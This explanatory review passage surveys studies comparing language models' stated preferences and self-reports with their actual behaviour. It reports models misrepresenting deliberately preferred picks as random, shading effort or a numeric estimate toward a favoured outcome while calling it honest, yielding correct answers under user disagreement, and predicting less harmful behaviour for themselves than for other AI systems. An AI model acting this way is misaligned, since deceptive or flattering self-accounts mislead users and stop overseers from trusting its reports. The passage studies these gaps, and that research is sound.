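In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found that models' stated preferences affected their behaviour when they weren't supposed to. They asked models how much they liked various human leisure activities, then separately asked them to choose at random between two activities for a user. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had said they preferred. In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.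 If that result holds up, it is a direct exception to Zhou and Ackerman's finding.

### Letting models decline to choose

Researchers usually make models pick one of two answers, which can create a preference where there was none. Mahajan and colleagues tested how much this forced choice matters in 24 models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Claude. For each model, they made two rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, one from its picks between pairs of values and the other from its decisions in 3,000 dilemmas. Then they correlated the two rankings.

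When models always had to pick, the correlation between stated and acted preferences varied widely, and for Llama 3.1 405B it was about .2. It rose to about .7 when that model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the questions about values but still had to decide the dilemmas. The correlation generally rose for other models too. Mahajan and colleagues left the undecided answers out of the rankings, which removed many weak or arbitrary picks, much as surveys of people can count only confident yeses. Even the most decisive model declined to choose in about 48% of the comparisons between values.

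When models could also decline to decide the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Some gave a neutral answer to nearly every dilemma, which left too few decisions to produce a reliable ranking, so the drop doesn't mean the models acted against their stated values.

Stating a preference can commit a person to it and change what they do later. Mahajan and colleagues tried something similar with models, giving each one its own stated ranking as an instruction before the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring the models' decisions closer to their rankings, and the Claude models' decisions moved further away.

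Gu and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash about general principles and then about particular cases. For example, they asked whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then whether a car should swerve away from five pedestrians and hit one or two others. On average, the share of answers that followed a given principle changed by 37 percentage points between the two kinds of question for GPT-4.1 and by about 36 for Gemini.

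Some of these changes may come from asking different questions. A model doesn't contradict itself if it says that a sacrifice is acceptable but not that the car *should* make it. In another example, the general question was whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner. In the particular case, the model was told that it was Peter, who earns $80,000, and was asked which of two women he liked. The general question is about other people, so the answer doesn't state what the model would choose. Ajzen and Fishbein's rule about matching the question to the act would exclude both comparisons.

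### Describing their own decisions

Yamin and colleagues used better-matched questions to test whether models could describe the preferences behind their decisions. They gave patient descriptions to GPT-5 (with high and minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. For each patient, the model estimated the chance of a disease and separately diagnosed it, ruled it out or deferred the decision.

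Together these answers imply how heavily the model weighs each mistake. Suppose it puts the chance of disease at 20%, and missing a sick patient counts as ten times worse than a false alarm. Diagnosing the disease has an expected penalty of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and ruling it out has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so diagnosing is better. If missing the disease is only twice as bad, the expected penalty for ruling it out falls to 0.4, and that becomes the better choice. Deferring also has a penalty, and it is the best choice when that penalty is lower than the other two. From many such decisions, the researchers estimated the penalties that best explained each model's behaviour. They also asked the models what penalties they would use.

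| Model | Decisions that fit the costs it reported | Decisions that fit the costs inferred from its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |

Random guessing among three possible decisions would be right a third of the time, so GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did worse than chance at describing its own decisions. The inferred costs had an advantage because the researchers chose them to fit the decisions. In some settings the models deferred almost every time, which reveals little about how they would weigh the two kinds of error.

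A model may not have one fixed set of costs to describe. When the researchers added the model's own probability estimate to the prompt, the model deferred less and the inferred costs changed. People who chose between rental homes reported their priorities much more accurately, but they had just made a hundred such choices, whereas the models answered in a fresh conversation.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran the closest test of the press secretary idea in *Strangers to Themselves*. They asked six small and medium-sized models, along with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, to predict their own behaviour in nine sets of tests, including how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user disagreed. When the models saw just a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at only .04. The correlation rose to .24 when they saw the exact test questions,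 but their answers about AI systems in general correlated more strongly with their behaviour, at .28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated most strongly, at .35.

This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's finding that observers explained people's behaviour about as well as the people themselves did. The models seem to have applied general knowledge about AI assistants, without any special access to their own tendencies. Other tests found at best a limited match between self-report and behaviour. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models correctly named their most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), models' reports of their own wordiness correlated at only .12 with how much they wrote, though with 25 models that estimate is very uncertain.

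The errors Blandfort and Pawar found also made the models look better. The models' predictions of harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI systems in general. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in questions designed to measure their preferences than when playing strategic games.

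A neutral interpreter should not favour itself like this. The evolutionary explanation for a press secretary doesn't apply to language models, which have no ancestors that needed friends and allies, but training could produce the same bias if it rewards models for describing themselves as harmless. None of these studies tested the training explanation or varied what a model could gain by making a good impression.

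Models' written reasoning can sometimes help distinguish a confabulation from a lie. When Betley and colleagues asked for a random activity, the models usually presented their pick as random, even when a summary of their reasoning showed that they had deliberately chosen the one they preferred. In a person, that would be closer to lying. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and a good cause would receive money if the answer was below 40 million. In its reasoning, the model lowered its estimate in steps from 54 million to 36 million and repeatedly described the estimates as honest. That looks more like a rationalisation, though the written reasoning is itself a kind of self-report and may leave out what actually changed the answer.
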